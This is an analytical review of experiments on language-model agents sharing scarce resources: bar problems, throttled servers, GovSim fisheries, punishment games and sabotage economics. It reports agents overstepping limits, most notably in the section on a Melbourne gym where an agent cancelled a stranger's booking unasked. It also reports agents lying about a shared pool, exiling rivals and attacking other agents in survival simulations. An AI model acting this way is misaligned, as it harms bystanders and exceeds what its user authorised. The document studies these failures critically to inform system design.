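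When four agents shared two units of capacity, groups of larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. Both rates are well above the random baseline of 31.25%, but that baseline assumes agents randomise by a rule that serves the system, while the prompts told each agent to look after its own score. Agents randomising in their own interest would overload the system in 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to that rate, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

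Even that difference may not come from the size of the models. Mori and Johnson say the comparison was not fully controlled, because the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how the researchers added randomness to their choices. They give no confidence intervals. In groups of three large-model agents sharing one unit, personality alone made overload range from 25% when all three were risk-averse to 89% when all three were optimists. A somewhat different mix of personalities could easily account for a gap of 19 percentage points.

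Mori and Johnson sort the agents into three types by their behaviour. They place 19 of the 20 agents from their large-model experiments with four agents in a type whose members, on average, took part in an overload in only 20.6% of rounds. Overloading two units takes at least three of the four agents. If the 72.5% overload rate comes from those same runs, the average agent must have taken part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds, which is very hard to reconcile with the 20.6% figure.

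Correlated requests, which they attribute to capable models reasoning alike, can explain at most part of the overload. Every overload needs at least three requests, so a rate of 72.5% means that average demand was at least 0.725 × 3, or about 2.2 units. Correlation spreads demand out around its average but doesn't raise the average, so these agents must also have requested too often. In the groups with a single personality, a measure of how independently the agents acted was close to its maximum of 3, even for the optimists, who had an overload rate of 89%. Their requests didn't need to be correlated to overload the system, because each agent requested nearly all the time.

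The lower overload in risk-averse groups can hide the fact that some agents go long periods without getting anything. More than half of the agents with risk-averse prompts belonged to a type that made requests in only 20% of rounds. For agents of this type, the longest run without getting anything averaged 73.5 rounds, and three of them got nothing in 100 rounds. If such an agent ran a pump or a monitor, the device would effectively be switched off even though the shared system reported no overload.

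*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) reports a less discouraging result. Its twenty agents could talk to each other and move around a simulated space, and attendance settled slightly above the bar's capacity, according to Mori and Johnson's summary.

### Seven small models and a designed coin

Johnson followed up the bar experiments with *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, which varies the agents' sophistication in a more orderly way. Seven agents share a capacity of one to six units. They run on very small language models, with 124 million to 410 million parameters, of the sort that could fit inside a car or a medical device. The models never see any instructions. Each one receives a list of recent demand figures and predicts the next number, and outside code converts that prediction into p_LLM, the probability that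 demand will stay within capacity. The agent then requests a unit with probability

p_eff = p × p_LLM + (1 − p)(1 − p_LLM).

Here p is the agent's disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows its forecast, requesting when it predicts spare capacity, while an agent with p = 0 does the opposite, requesting when it predicts a crowd.

| Level | How the seven agents decide |
|---|---|
| 1 | Identical agents, each requesting independently with probability C/N |
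| 2 | Identical models, with dispositions that adapt to results |
| 3 | Different models, all following their forecasts |
| 4 | Different models, with dispositions that adapt |
| 5 | As level 4, with a rule that forms the agents into groups |

Johnson derived the results for the first two levels mathematically and simulated the other three, with twenty runs of 500 rounds at each capacity. When C/N was below about 0.5, level 1 had the least overload and level 2 the most. When C/N was above about 0.6, levels 4 and 5 had almost no overload. The curves for all five levels crossed at a C/N of about 0.5, and the curves for levels 4 and 5 also crossed near that value in groups of eleven and fifteen.

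Johnson concludes from this that sophistication hurts when resources are scarce and helps when they are plentiful. He suggests that a city with seven electric vehicles and two charging stations should run identical cheap firmware. But the simplest agents won because their designer gave them the request probability C/N, which depends on both the capacity and the size of the group. That is already an allocation rule, because it sets each agent's chance and leaves the agents nothing to work out. With one unit for seven agents, it produces overload about 26% of the time. Cheap firmware without that number built in might request in every round and overload the chargers permanently. The experiment does support the claim that a well-chosen lottery beats seven small models guessing at each other's behaviour, but this result has little to do with intelligence.

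The comparison is also uneven when capacity is plentiful. The C/N rule sets average demand equal to capacity, so with five units for seven agents it overloads in about 36% of rounds. The level 5 agents kept demand at around three or four units even when more were available. Seven agents flipping fair coins would also average 3.5 requests, and would exceed five units only 6% of the time. At least part of level 5's advantage under abundance therefore came from leaving capacity unused.

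In the scarcest case, with one unit for seven agents, the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds at level 5, while the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Johnson describes these agents as profiting from collective failure, but his scoring also counts holding back during an overload as a win. The system stayed within capacity in only 8.5% of rounds, so at least 75.7 of those 84.2 percentage points came from rounds in which the winning agent got nothing. In a hospital ward where devices share a wireless channel, one of Johnson's examples, a monitor that kept winning this way would hardly ever send data.

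The design also helps explain why overload was so frequent. Johnson spread the starting dispositions evenly from 0 to 1, so three of the seven agents began with a tendency to request when they predicted a crowd. With only one or two units available, that prediction is usually right, and requests from those three agents are enough to exceed capacity.

The program also set the rules for forming groups at level 5. Agents built up loyalty to their group when it did well, left when their loyalty fell too low, and joined the group whose disposition best matched their own. They usually ended up in two opposing blocs of three and one loner. If the blocs always did the opposite of each other, demand would be three or four units in every round, which would always overload a capacity of two and never a capacity of four. This largely explains a crossover near one half. In groups of fifteen, adding the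 grouping rule to level 4 reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points at a C/N of 0.4 and increased it by 8.9 points at 0.67. Johnson acknowledges that it is an open question whether agents would form such groups without being programmed to.

### When asking for too much is the best response

In the bar game, an agent that expects a crowd does better to stay out. Many computer systems give no such reason for restraint. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* describes an experiment in which five services, for images, text, video, code and voice, share a server with 20 units of computing power per round. Each service has its own agent, which requests between 2 and 8 units, and more computing power always improves that agent's work. If the requests add up to 20 or less, every agent gets what it asked for. If they add up to more, the server throttles everyone. An agent that asks for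 x while the others ask for Y in total then receives

x × (20/(x + Y))² = 400x/(x + Y)².

Because of the square, each agent gets only a quarter of what it asked for if requests reach twice the capacity. This penalty falls on all five agents, but the benefit of a larger request goes to the one that makes it. The derivative of the expression with respect to x is 400(Y − x)/(x + Y)³, which is positive as long as x is less than Y. This always holds during an overload, because the other four agents request at least 8 units between them and no agent can request more than 8. An agent therefore gets more by asking for more, whatever the others do and whether or not the server is overloaded.

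Every self-interested agent therefore asks for 8. Total demand is 40, and each agent receives 8 × (20/40)² = 2 units. If each had asked for 4, each would have received 4. Together they get only 10 of the 20 units the server could have delivered, which is a worse outcome than in the polling race. One agent cannot fix this by asking for less. If it cuts its request from 8 to 4 while the others still ask for 8, its own share falls from 2 units to about 1.2, and each of the others gets about 2.5. Conversely, if all five agents are asking for 4 and one raises its request to 8, it receives about 5.6 units and the others drop to about 2.8 each.

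A penalty of this type would have to be much harsher to make agents cut back. Suppose the server raised the fraction 20/(x + Y) to the power k instead of squaring it. An agent would then gain by asking for more as long as (k − 1)x was less than Y. With five equal requests, Y is 4x, so k would have to be greater than 5 before any agent gained by cutting back. With ten agents, k would have to be greater than 10. The penalty is too weak because it is spread over all the agents, which a quota or a price for each agent would avoid.

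The researchers tried to solve the problem by changing the agents' instructions. One prompt put the quality of the agent's own work first and avoiding throttling second, another reversed the order, and a third stated both goals without ranking them. Each condition lasted five rounds, and the agents received a report on allocations and throttling after every round. The second and third prompts reduced throttling, but none of the three ended it. Some agents consistently refused to lower their requests and relied on the others to do so.

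That experiment was small, with three repetitions of each condition, and a better prompt might improve the results. But one research team wrote the instructions for all five services, and no one would have that much control over a server whose users bring their own agents.

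## Depletion when agents draw on a stock that regrows

A lake that agents overfish in May has fewer fish in June, even if everyone has since become more careful, whereas a server that they overload one day has its full capacity back the next. A bad enough mistake can deplete a stock like the lake's permanently. Agents that share such a stock therefore need to forecast how it will change and care enough about later rounds to hold back now.

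### How a small excess empties a lake

Suppose five agents share a stock of 100 units. In each round they all take some at the same time, and whatever remains then doubles, up to a limit of 100:

Sₜ₊₁ = min(100, 2(Sₜ − Hₜ)),

where Sₜ is the stock at the start of round t and Hₜ is the total harvest. If each agent takes 10, the 50 units left over double to 100, and this can go on forever. If each takes 12, the first round leaves 40 units and the second leaves 20. The third round then starts with 40 units, but the agents want 60. By the time the stock is gone each agent has had 32 units, compared with 120 over twelve rounds of taking 10.

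| Stock at the start of | 10 each | 12 each | 12 each once, then 10 | 12 each once, 6 once, then 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Round 2 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Round 3 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Round 4 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 100 |

After one greedy round, the lake's stock keeps shrinking even if the agents go back to taking 10 units each. They can harvest at most half the stock without shrinking it, so a stock of 80 supports only 8 units each. The agents can repair the damage by taking 6 each for one round, which means each gives up 4 units after gaining 2 in the greedy round. If they wait another round, they have to give up more.

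Even a tiny excess harvest is enough to deplete the stock. For a constant total harvest H, the stock holds steady only at 2H, and any shortfall below that level doubles every round. If one agent takes 11 units while the other four take 10 each, H is 51 and the steady level is 102. A stock of 100 starts 2 units below that level, and is then 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 units below it in later rounds, so the sixth round starts with only 38 units. By contrast, a server with a capacity of 50 requests per round that received 51 could turn one away each time, and the shortfall would not grow.

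### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

Garrett Hardin's essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) describes a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds an animal gets all the proceeds from it, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. The lake works the same way if one more round remains and the agents will split whatever is left equally. An agent that takes one extra unit now gains 1 but leaves two fewer units for the final round. It loses 0.4 from its own share, and the other four agents lose 1.6 between them.

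Hardin didn't think appeals to conscience would help, because people who held back would lose out to those who didn't. A single booking agent told to ask only once would lose out in the same way. Hardin favoured private ownership or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon."

His argument is weaker when the users are patient and there is no known final round. Suppose each agent takes 10 units a round as long as all the others do, but takes as much as it can once anyone has taken more. An agent that breaks the arrangement does best by taking all 60 units that the other four leave, after which nothing remains. If it values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, taking 10 forever is worth 10/(1 − δ), which is at least 60 when δ is 5/6 (about 83%) or more. Five purely selfish agents with that much patience can therefore sustain the lake. They can also empty it at once, because an agent that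 expects the others to take everything has no reason to leave anything.

Elinor Ostrom objected in *Governing the Commons* that real herders, unlike Hardin's, can often talk, watch each other and change the rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. An official fined offenders and kept half of each fine. Ostrom found similar arrangements in forests and irrigation systems, some of them centuries old. Hardin conceded in 1998 that he should have written about the "unmanaged" commons.

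Ostrom listed eight design principles that long-lived arrangements tended to share, three of which seem especially relevant to AI agents. The first is clear boundaries on who may use the resource. These are harder to draw in software because a user can run several copies of an agent. If a sixth agent is added to the lake and each takes 10 units, the total is 60, and the stock runs out as it did when five agents took 12 each. Boundaries therefore have to apply to users, not just to agents. The second principle, monitoring, should be easier than in a village, since the system that hands out the resource can record every withdrawal. The third, graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offences, is the most doubtful because it assumes that the offender will respond to a penalty.

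### GovSim

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, put language models in charge of a lake almost identical to this one. Their simulation, GovSim, has five agents that all run on the same model. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch. The program carries out all five choices and reports who took what, and the agents then discuss the situation in ordinary language. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. A run lasts at most twelve months. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and factories that pollute a river.

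GPT-4o did best over five runs of each version. Its groups kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53.3% of runs, compared with 46.7% for Claude 3 Opus, 40% for GPT-4 Turbo, 20% for Qwen-110B and 6.7% for GPT-4. Groups running on eight other models, including Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-70B, never did. With most of those eight, the agents emptied the stock in the first month, before they could talk to each other. Even the groups that lasted often fished too cautiously. Perfect management would have given each agent 120 units, and GPT-4o's agents averaged 66.

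In one variation, Piatti and colleagues started with four agents and added a newcomer after three months, told to maximise its own profit. GPT-4o's survival rate dropped from 53.3% to 33.3%. In another, they removed the discussions for the four best-surviving models, and overuse rose by 21% or 22% (the paper gives both figures).

Asking agents to consider "What if everybody does that?" lengthened survival by four months on average. The researchers also added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a specified sustainable amount. The agents may have needed only that number, not the moral reasoning. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves this sentence out of its own version of GovSim because the sentence supplies the reasoning that a coordination method is supposed to produce.

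Hammond and colleagues use GovSim as their main evidence that AI agents could replicate or even accelerate the tragedy of the commons. They add that when one agent starts to overuse a resource, others often respond by taking more. They also worry that if companies' agents use or manage communication networks, web services and roads, these could become inaccessible to all but a few powerful actors. The concern is reasonable, but the 53.3% survival rate is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because later experiments with the same model gave very different results.

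### One model, four answers

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake version with three runs per model. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and the newer DeepSeek-V3 kept the lake from running out for all twelve months in every run. GPT-4o-mini took 20 units per agent and emptied the lake in the first month. When given the "what if everybody" sentence, it took the sustainable 10 every month and got the perfect score of 120, which supports the idea that it hadn't known the sustainable amount before.

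They also tested the reverse problem, in which the agents shared a house and had to remove rubbish before it built up. The mathematics was equivalent, but eight of the eleven models lasted twelve months in every run, compared with three of the same eleven at the lake. Some groups discussed taking turns, which never came up in the fishing version. Failure at the lake is therefore not good evidence that a model can't manage a stock at all.

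In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents that cannot talk to each other share a pool worth $120 that doubles each round. Groups running on GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o and even GPT-4o-mini preserved it in all five runs, while o4-mini did so in only two. The successful groups apparently didn't need to talk, but they also had much less temptation to overharvest than agents in GovSim, where fish that nobody catches earn nothing that month. In Borah's game, each agent earns a quarter of whatever stays in the pool. Taking $3 earns an agent 1 point but reduces its earnings from the pool by 0.75, so it gains only 0.25, while the group loses 2.

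Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) made the lake harder to manage in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* by using eight agents and having what was left after each harvest grow by a random factor between 1 and 3. No GPT-4o group without a leader survived all six rounds.

| Study | Set-up | GPT-4o runs in which the stock lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | Five agents that talk; lake, pasture and river | 53.3% |
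| Curvo and colleagues | Five agents that talk; lake only | 100% |
| Borah | Four agents that cannot talk; unused stock also pays | 100% |
| Faulkner and colleagues | Eight agents that talk; random regrowth, no leader | 0% |

Each of these survival rates describes a model in a particular game and does not measure GPT-4o's general tendency to cooperate.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that more recent models can also deplete a stock. Four agents, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3, each try to keep their own electricity supply going by drawing on a shared reserve. They can't talk to each other or see what the others take. The reserve regrows fastest when it is half full, and draining it too far reduces how much it can hold later.

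All three models preserved the reserve when total demand was no higher than its fastest rate of regrowth. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, all three overdrew it. At 20%, the average reserve fell below the level at which it regrows fastest within five to seven rounds, and the agents' own service later got worse.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that rational, selfish agents would have sustained the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, contrary to what Hardin's logic would predict. The models instead behaved like "impatient optimisers." That phrase describes their pattern of withdrawals but doesn't explain it. Agents might produce much the same pattern if they failed to predict regrowth or expected the others to drain the reserve anyway.

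### Leaders, punishments and laws

Faulkner and colleagues tested elected leaders in the harder version of the lake simulation. Agents chose one of four candidates, whose personalities ranged from altruistic to competitive, based on the policies they proposed. The winner led the discussion but could not set anyone's catch. Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders lasted 128.6% longer than groups without leaders and caught 55.4% more.

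It is less clear that the elections themselves made the difference. The candidates fished too, and the more altruistic ones took very little, so adding them to the group could have saved fish even without elections. GPT-4o groups with one permanent, group-minded leader and seven ordinary members survived in 90% of runs, compared with 63% for groups with elected leaders when the agents had instructions to be truthful, and they shared the catch more equally. No group with a permanent competitive leader survived. Elections therefore seem useful mainly because they protect a group from being stuck with a bad leader.

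Punishment has a much worse record. Most of the experiments use a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone, so there is no stock to deplete. When the players are people, letting them pay to punish each other usually raises contributions. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that it lowered contributions in four of nine models, and that they collapsed furthest in the models that punished most. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports no gain from punishment at any model size tested. These results are a reason to be wary of copying human institutions directly, although paying to punish anyone you like is quite different from Ostrom's small, escalating penalties for breaking an agreed rule.

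Results are also mixed on whether reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperate better. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents choose each round whether to join a group that allows punishment. According to Borah's summary, reasoning models were more likely to stay out of this group and benefit from other players' contributions without contributing themselves. But reasoning helped in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), where agents could make binding rules.

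Rehm's five agents share a GovSim lake and write laws as short computer programs, which the system enforces if a majority approves them. Each agent needs 7 units a round and starves if it runs out of savings. When fish were plentiful, lawmaking raised the share of groups that lasted twelve rounds without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity shrank until it could provide only 28 units a round, enough for four of the five agents, and lawmaking alone raised that share from zero to 2.5%.

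Two changes each raised the success rate to 27.5%. The first was extended reasoning. Groups that used it passed nearly three times as many laws, and all eleven successful groups had exiled at least one member. Rehm's measure still counts such groups as successful, provided nobody starves. The second change was a treasury of 100 units that the agents could vote to share out. Ten of the eleven successful groups with a treasury kept all five members, and proposals to exile anyone almost disappeared. This is the result the abundance test should give if scarcity was the agents' reason for removing each other.

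Reasoning may help when agents can bind everybody to a rule and hurt when each can keep its own money, but no experiment here compares the two situations directly. Voters also responded to how a law presented its consequences. In a controlled replay, they approved a removal 8.3% of the time when the ballot named the victim, and 54.7% of the time when the same law postponed the removal and named nobody.

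### When agents talk to save the stock

Agents can save a stock by acting on a rival, either by exiling it or, less obviously, by persuading it to take less. Curvo and colleagues placed one GPT-4o-mini agent among four running on DeepSeek-V3. The GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month, then cut its catch to a sustainable level after the others objected, and the lake lasted all twelve months in every run. If an anonymous load had replaced the DeepSeek agents and caught the same amount of fish, the GPT-4o-mini agent would not have changed its behaviour. By the substitution test, then, the agents were connected through more than the lake.

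Persuading another agent counts as interference under the definition used here because it changes that agent's information, even though the whole group benefits. Sanctions are also interference because they target a particular member. A rule that blocked every way for agents to influence each other would therefore block much of what Ostrom's communities relied on.

But talking is not a reliable safeguard. With three DeepSeek agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three lasted, and with two DeepSeek agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake collapsed before anyone could speak. Agents may also agree on a catch that is too large. In one published conversation, a DeepSeek agent responds to another agent's catch of 20 tons by suggesting 10 each from then on. If the other four had caught 10 each, the lake would have refilled only to 80, and further catches of 10 each would have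 continued to deplete it. This might explain why four GPT-4 Turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average, since at those catches the lake runs out in the fourth month.

Agents can also use the same channel to lie. In some of Borah's games, one agent, the "king", chooses last and may take everything that remains. GPT-4o groups with a king preserved the pool in every run, but in only 60% of runs when the king could also announce a false figure for the pool's size. GPT-5 groups never survived with a king, but they always survived with a "boss", who also chose last and could take at most $30. The role names differed too, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that a simple cap can matter more than the agents' good intentions.

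A cap also works without any conversation between the agents. If GovSim's program limited each of the five agents to a tenth of the current stock, together they could never take more than half, and the lake would never shrink. An agent could still lie to its rivals to make them take less than their share, or organise a vote to exile one of them. But the agents that shared the energy reserve drained it even though they had no way to deceive or remove anyone.

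## When agents act on their rivals

The agents that drained the energy reserve decided only how much to take each round. An agent that can interfere with its rivals must also choose which ones to target. A target may retaliate or find allies, and the agent can form alliances of its own or lie to remove a rival.

*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a simulated world where food was scarce. One language-model agent, whose instructions stressed its own survival and reproduction, attacked another agent with the same instructions. It reasoned that an agent of its own type was the most dangerous because it would compete for the same niche. The first attack cut the victim's health from 20 points to 14. The victim never hit back. It spent its turns proposing joint hunts to a coalition of agents with more moral instructions, but the coalition ignored it. By step 15, the coalition had eliminated the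 attacker, which had no allies left.

You couldn't predict any of this from the total amount of food the agents ate. Agents that can harm each other can also form alliances to share the burden of removing a rival, as well as to limit their catch from a shared lake. Deception can be subtler. In *The Energy Society* (2026), where agents shut down when they run out of a budget for generating text, agents in a competitive setting sometimes made self-serving recommendations.

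### When sabotage pays

Economists have studied sabotage mostly among employees. Edward Lazear argued in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989) that when a firm pays workers by rank, a worker can get ahead either by doing better or by making colleagues do worse. A bigger gap between the winner's pay and the loser's encourages both, so a firm whose workers can easily harm each other may do better with a smaller gap. *Sabotage in contests: a survey* (2015), by Subhasish Chowdhury and Oliver Gürtler, reviews later research, which suggests that the strongest contestants attract most of the sabotage.

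*Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) gives a simple formula for what a saboteur gains, in a model of contests whose entrants evaluate each other. An agent with a score of v wins with probability v/S, where S is the sum of all the scores. If it lowers a rival's score by b, its chance of winning rises by

v/(S − b) − v/S = bv/[S(S − b)].

Suppose ten equally good agents compete for one $10 prize. Knocking out a rival raises an agent's chance of winning from 1/10 to 1/9, which is worth 11 cents. With three agents, the chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2, which is worth $1.67, so sabotage is much more tempting in a small group. In the larger group, most of the benefit goes to the other eight agents, just as bystanders got most of the benefit when one agent cancelled another's request in the gym's draw. According to the paper, Kai Konrad made this point in 2000.

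Each removal is worth more than the one before. Removing the ninth rival is worth $5, because it turns an even chance into a certainty. The paper concludes that an agent will sabotage all its strong rivals if each act of sabotage costs less than the gain from the final one. That condition is too weak, because removing all nine rivals at $2 each would cost $18 and add only $9 to the agent's expected winnings. Removing them all is profitable only if each removal costs less than $1. But an agent that can remove a rival with one nearly free request does best by removing all of them.

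How much damage a given effort does also matters. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025) models two groups competing for a prize that some of their own members don't want to win, so those members may sabotage their own side. Let θ be the constructive effort that one unit of sabotage cancels out. If the keenest member of each group values winning at $10, and the unhappiest member of either group would lose $5 from it, every equilibrium in which each player makes a definite choice involves some sabotage once θ is above 1. The setting is unusual, but software can make θ very large because one cancellation can undo weeks of waiting.

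### Who gets the victim's share

When agents divide a resource instead of competing for a single prize, the allocation rule determines what happens to a disabled agent's share. Suppose five agents each hold 4 of a server's 20 units of computing power, and one disables another. If the server divides the freed units equally, each of the four survivors has 5 units, a gain of 25%. If the freed units go to the first agent to request them, the attacker can have its request ready and take all 4. If quotas are fixed, no agent gains and the 4 units go unused.

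The victim's possible response also matters. Suppose the operator removes the attacker from the server after a failed attack, so the attacker loses its own 4 units. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the attacker's average gain under equal division is p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4, which is positive only if p is above 80%.

| What happens to the victim's 4 units | Attacker gains | Three bystanders gain | Attack pays if it succeeds |
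|---|---|---|---|
| The survivors share them equally | 1 unit | 3 units | More than 80% of the time |
| The attacker claims them first | 4 units | Nothing | More than 50% of the time |
| They stay idle | Nothing | Nothing | Never |

An alliance can make it worthwhile to attack a rival when no agent would do so alone. Suppose five agents divide 20 units equally, and knocking out one of them takes effort worth 1.5 units. Each survivor's share rises from 4 units to 5, so a lone attacker loses half a unit overall. Two allies that split the effort gain 2 units between them and together come out half a unit ahead. Each success also makes the next attack more attractive, because the survivors' shares grow by a larger amount each time, from 5 units to 6.7, then 10 and finally 20.

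Fixed quotas remove this reward, but when an agent stops, even if it only crashed, its fifth of the server sits idle until somebody reassigns it. The operator could delay redistribution until it has found out why the agent stopped. Quotas also fail if the attacker can use the victim's quota under the victim's name, so they need some access control to work. They also do nothing to deter an attacker that wants its rival's customers rather than its computing power.

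### An alliance in a queue

In the example above, attackers destroy a rival's claim, but a rival can also lose because two others help each other. This happened in an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Three agents, A, B and C, share one GPU, a type of processor that AI systems use heavily. Each has the same job, which has a six-hour first stage and a four-hour second stage. The GPU costs $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour for the next 24, and each stage must fit within one price period. Every agent starts with $180, exactly enough for a first stage at the cheap rate, and earns $500 for completing it. That doesn't cover a second stage at the high rate, which costs $600, so an agent that runs out of cheap hours can't finish.

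The queue starts in the order A, B, C. An agent that completes a stage goes to the back and can also use a move called GUARANTEE to put one other agent at the front. The agents aim to complete both stages for as little money as possible. In four of six trials, A used the move after its first stage, always for C.

A never chose B, but that means little because B was already next and, as A noted, moving it to the front would have changed nothing. A helped C in four of six trials, which could easily be chance. An agent that decided by coin toss would help C at least four times in about a third of such experiments. The reasons A gave are more informative, if they reflect how it decided. In several trials it described C as an ally with which it could use the remaining cheap hours. In others it expected the same profit either way, but observed that the move "introduces instability for my competitors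 at no cost to me."

When the move was free, the GPU tended to run the stages in the order A, C, A, C. A ran its first stage for six hours and put C ahead of B. C then ran its first stage for six hours and put A ahead of B. A completed its second stage in four hours and put C first again. C used the last four cheap hours, and B never started. C took a risk by helping A, because A would have finished its job by the time C needed help again. But C had no better option, since running B's first stage next would have left only two cheap hours.

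The researchers did not test a plain queue without GUARANTEE, but its result follows from the rules. All three agents complete their first stages in 18 hours, leaving two cheap hours. A second stage takes longer than that, and no agent can afford one after the cheap hours end.

| Queue | Order of stages | Cheap hours used | First stages completed | Whole jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A, B, C | 18 | 3 | 0 |
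| GUARANTEE is free | A, C, A, C | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| GUARANTEE costs $80 | A, C, A | 16 | 2 | 1 |

The alliance is unfair to B, which misses the $500 it would have earned in the plain queue. But the alliance allows two jobs to be completed, and no other order could complete more, because each job needs ten cheap hours. Whether the alliance does harm overall depends on what the first stages are worth on their own. The three agents would earn $1,500 in rewards from the plain queue and only $1,000 with the alliance. Drawing lots for two ten-hour slots would also complete two jobs, and B would have a two-in-three chance of getting a slot.

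The $80 fee made things worse in most respects. A and C still helped each other once, but A had no reason to pay again after finishing its own job. B then reached the front with four cheap hours left, too few for its first stage, and C missed its chance to finish. C had paid $80 to help A and got nothing for it. *Emergent Risks* nevertheless reports fewer "monopolization failures" with the fee. Its definition requires some of the agents to have used the entire cheap period, so an outcome that wastes the last four hours isn't counted.

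The agents chose to favour each other, but the designers gave them the power to reorder the queue, and the paper acknowledges that the rules create an incentive for A and C to team up. Some of the numbers are also puzzling. The paper reports that C responded to A's help by helping A in four of six trials and B in the other two, although A had helped C in only four.

### The gym in Melbourne

In 2026, an AI agent in Melbourne removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, although the booking system wasn't designed to allow this. Andrew Bird, who works for an Australian AI company, was tired of competing for popular classes, so he had OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks, book them using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Australian broadcaster ABC News reported the incident on 10 August, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates it to 30 April.

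In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird writes that his agent found it could book classes months before the gym meant to release them. He adds that it "could cancel other members's reservations", but he doesn't mention that it cancelled any. ABC reports, and other outlets repeat, that Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class when the agent cancelled the reservation of the person in first place. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the agent's message, which describes the cancellation as a test and adds, "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already."

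IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* claims that Bird took first place, but this contradicts the agent's message. Removing the person at the front moves everyone else up one place, so the people in second and third gained as much as Bird did, as Konrad's point about bystanders would suggest. When Bird asked the agent to undo the cancellation, it apologised and told him the removed person would have to rejoin at the back.

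Reports differ on what Bird asked the agent. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says he asked it to move him up the list. The Australian technology magazine Information Age and IBTimes UK report that he asked whether it could. The American broadcaster PBS mentions only the original request to book a class. Android Authority's *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (2026) stresses that he never asked it to remove anyone, and none of the other accounts suggests he did.

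It matters whether Bird asked the agent if moving up was possible or asked it to move him up. In the first case, the agent answered by trying it on a real person. In the second, he was asking for something it could hardly do without displacing somebody, whether or not he realised this. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber-security agency, treats the case as a risk of "specification gaming", in which an agent technically achieves its goal in a way that conflicts with what the user intended.

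The booking system did not enforce the limit on how far ahead members could book, which let the agent take places before other members could ask for them. This is resource competition. The system also did not check who was allowed to cancel a booking, which let the agent interfere with a rival. Fixing one fault would not have fixed the other.

The removed member had little opportunity to respond, as IBTimes UK found no sign that anyone had told them why their booking disappeared. Criminal law may not deter such actions. The Australian offences that seem most relevant require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised, and Bird had only asked about a gym class. No charges have been reported. The agent reported the faults to the software supplier and suggested fixes, but only after Bird told it to.

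ASD advises people to limit agents to low-risk tasks and to approve their actions, especially where other people may be affected. Approval would have helped if the agent had told Bird it was about to cancel a stranger's booking, but much less if it had only asked whether to move him up the list. A check in the booking system would have protected the stranger either way.

### Does scarcity make agents attack?

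The gym incident involved a shortage of places, but it can't show whether scarcity itself makes agents more aggressive. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested this more directly in a simulated world modelled on Sugarscape, a simulation of agents gathering food on a grid. Agents lose energy every step and die if they run out. They can move, reproduce, send messages, share energy, and attack.

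In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash attacked in 50%. The other five models, including Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave some of its energy away in 83.3% of trials. The paper concludes that aggression emerges only in larger models, but Gemini-2.5-Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro, and GPT-4.1 didn't attack.

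These percentages and their standard deviations fit six trials per model, so GPT-4o's 83.3% would be five attacks. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 16.7%, which would be one attack. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the original attacks may therefore reflect genuine survival instincts. But the added sentence did not change the energy or the danger, so GPT-4o may just as plausibly have been responding to the kind of story it seemed to be in. With so few trials, a difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

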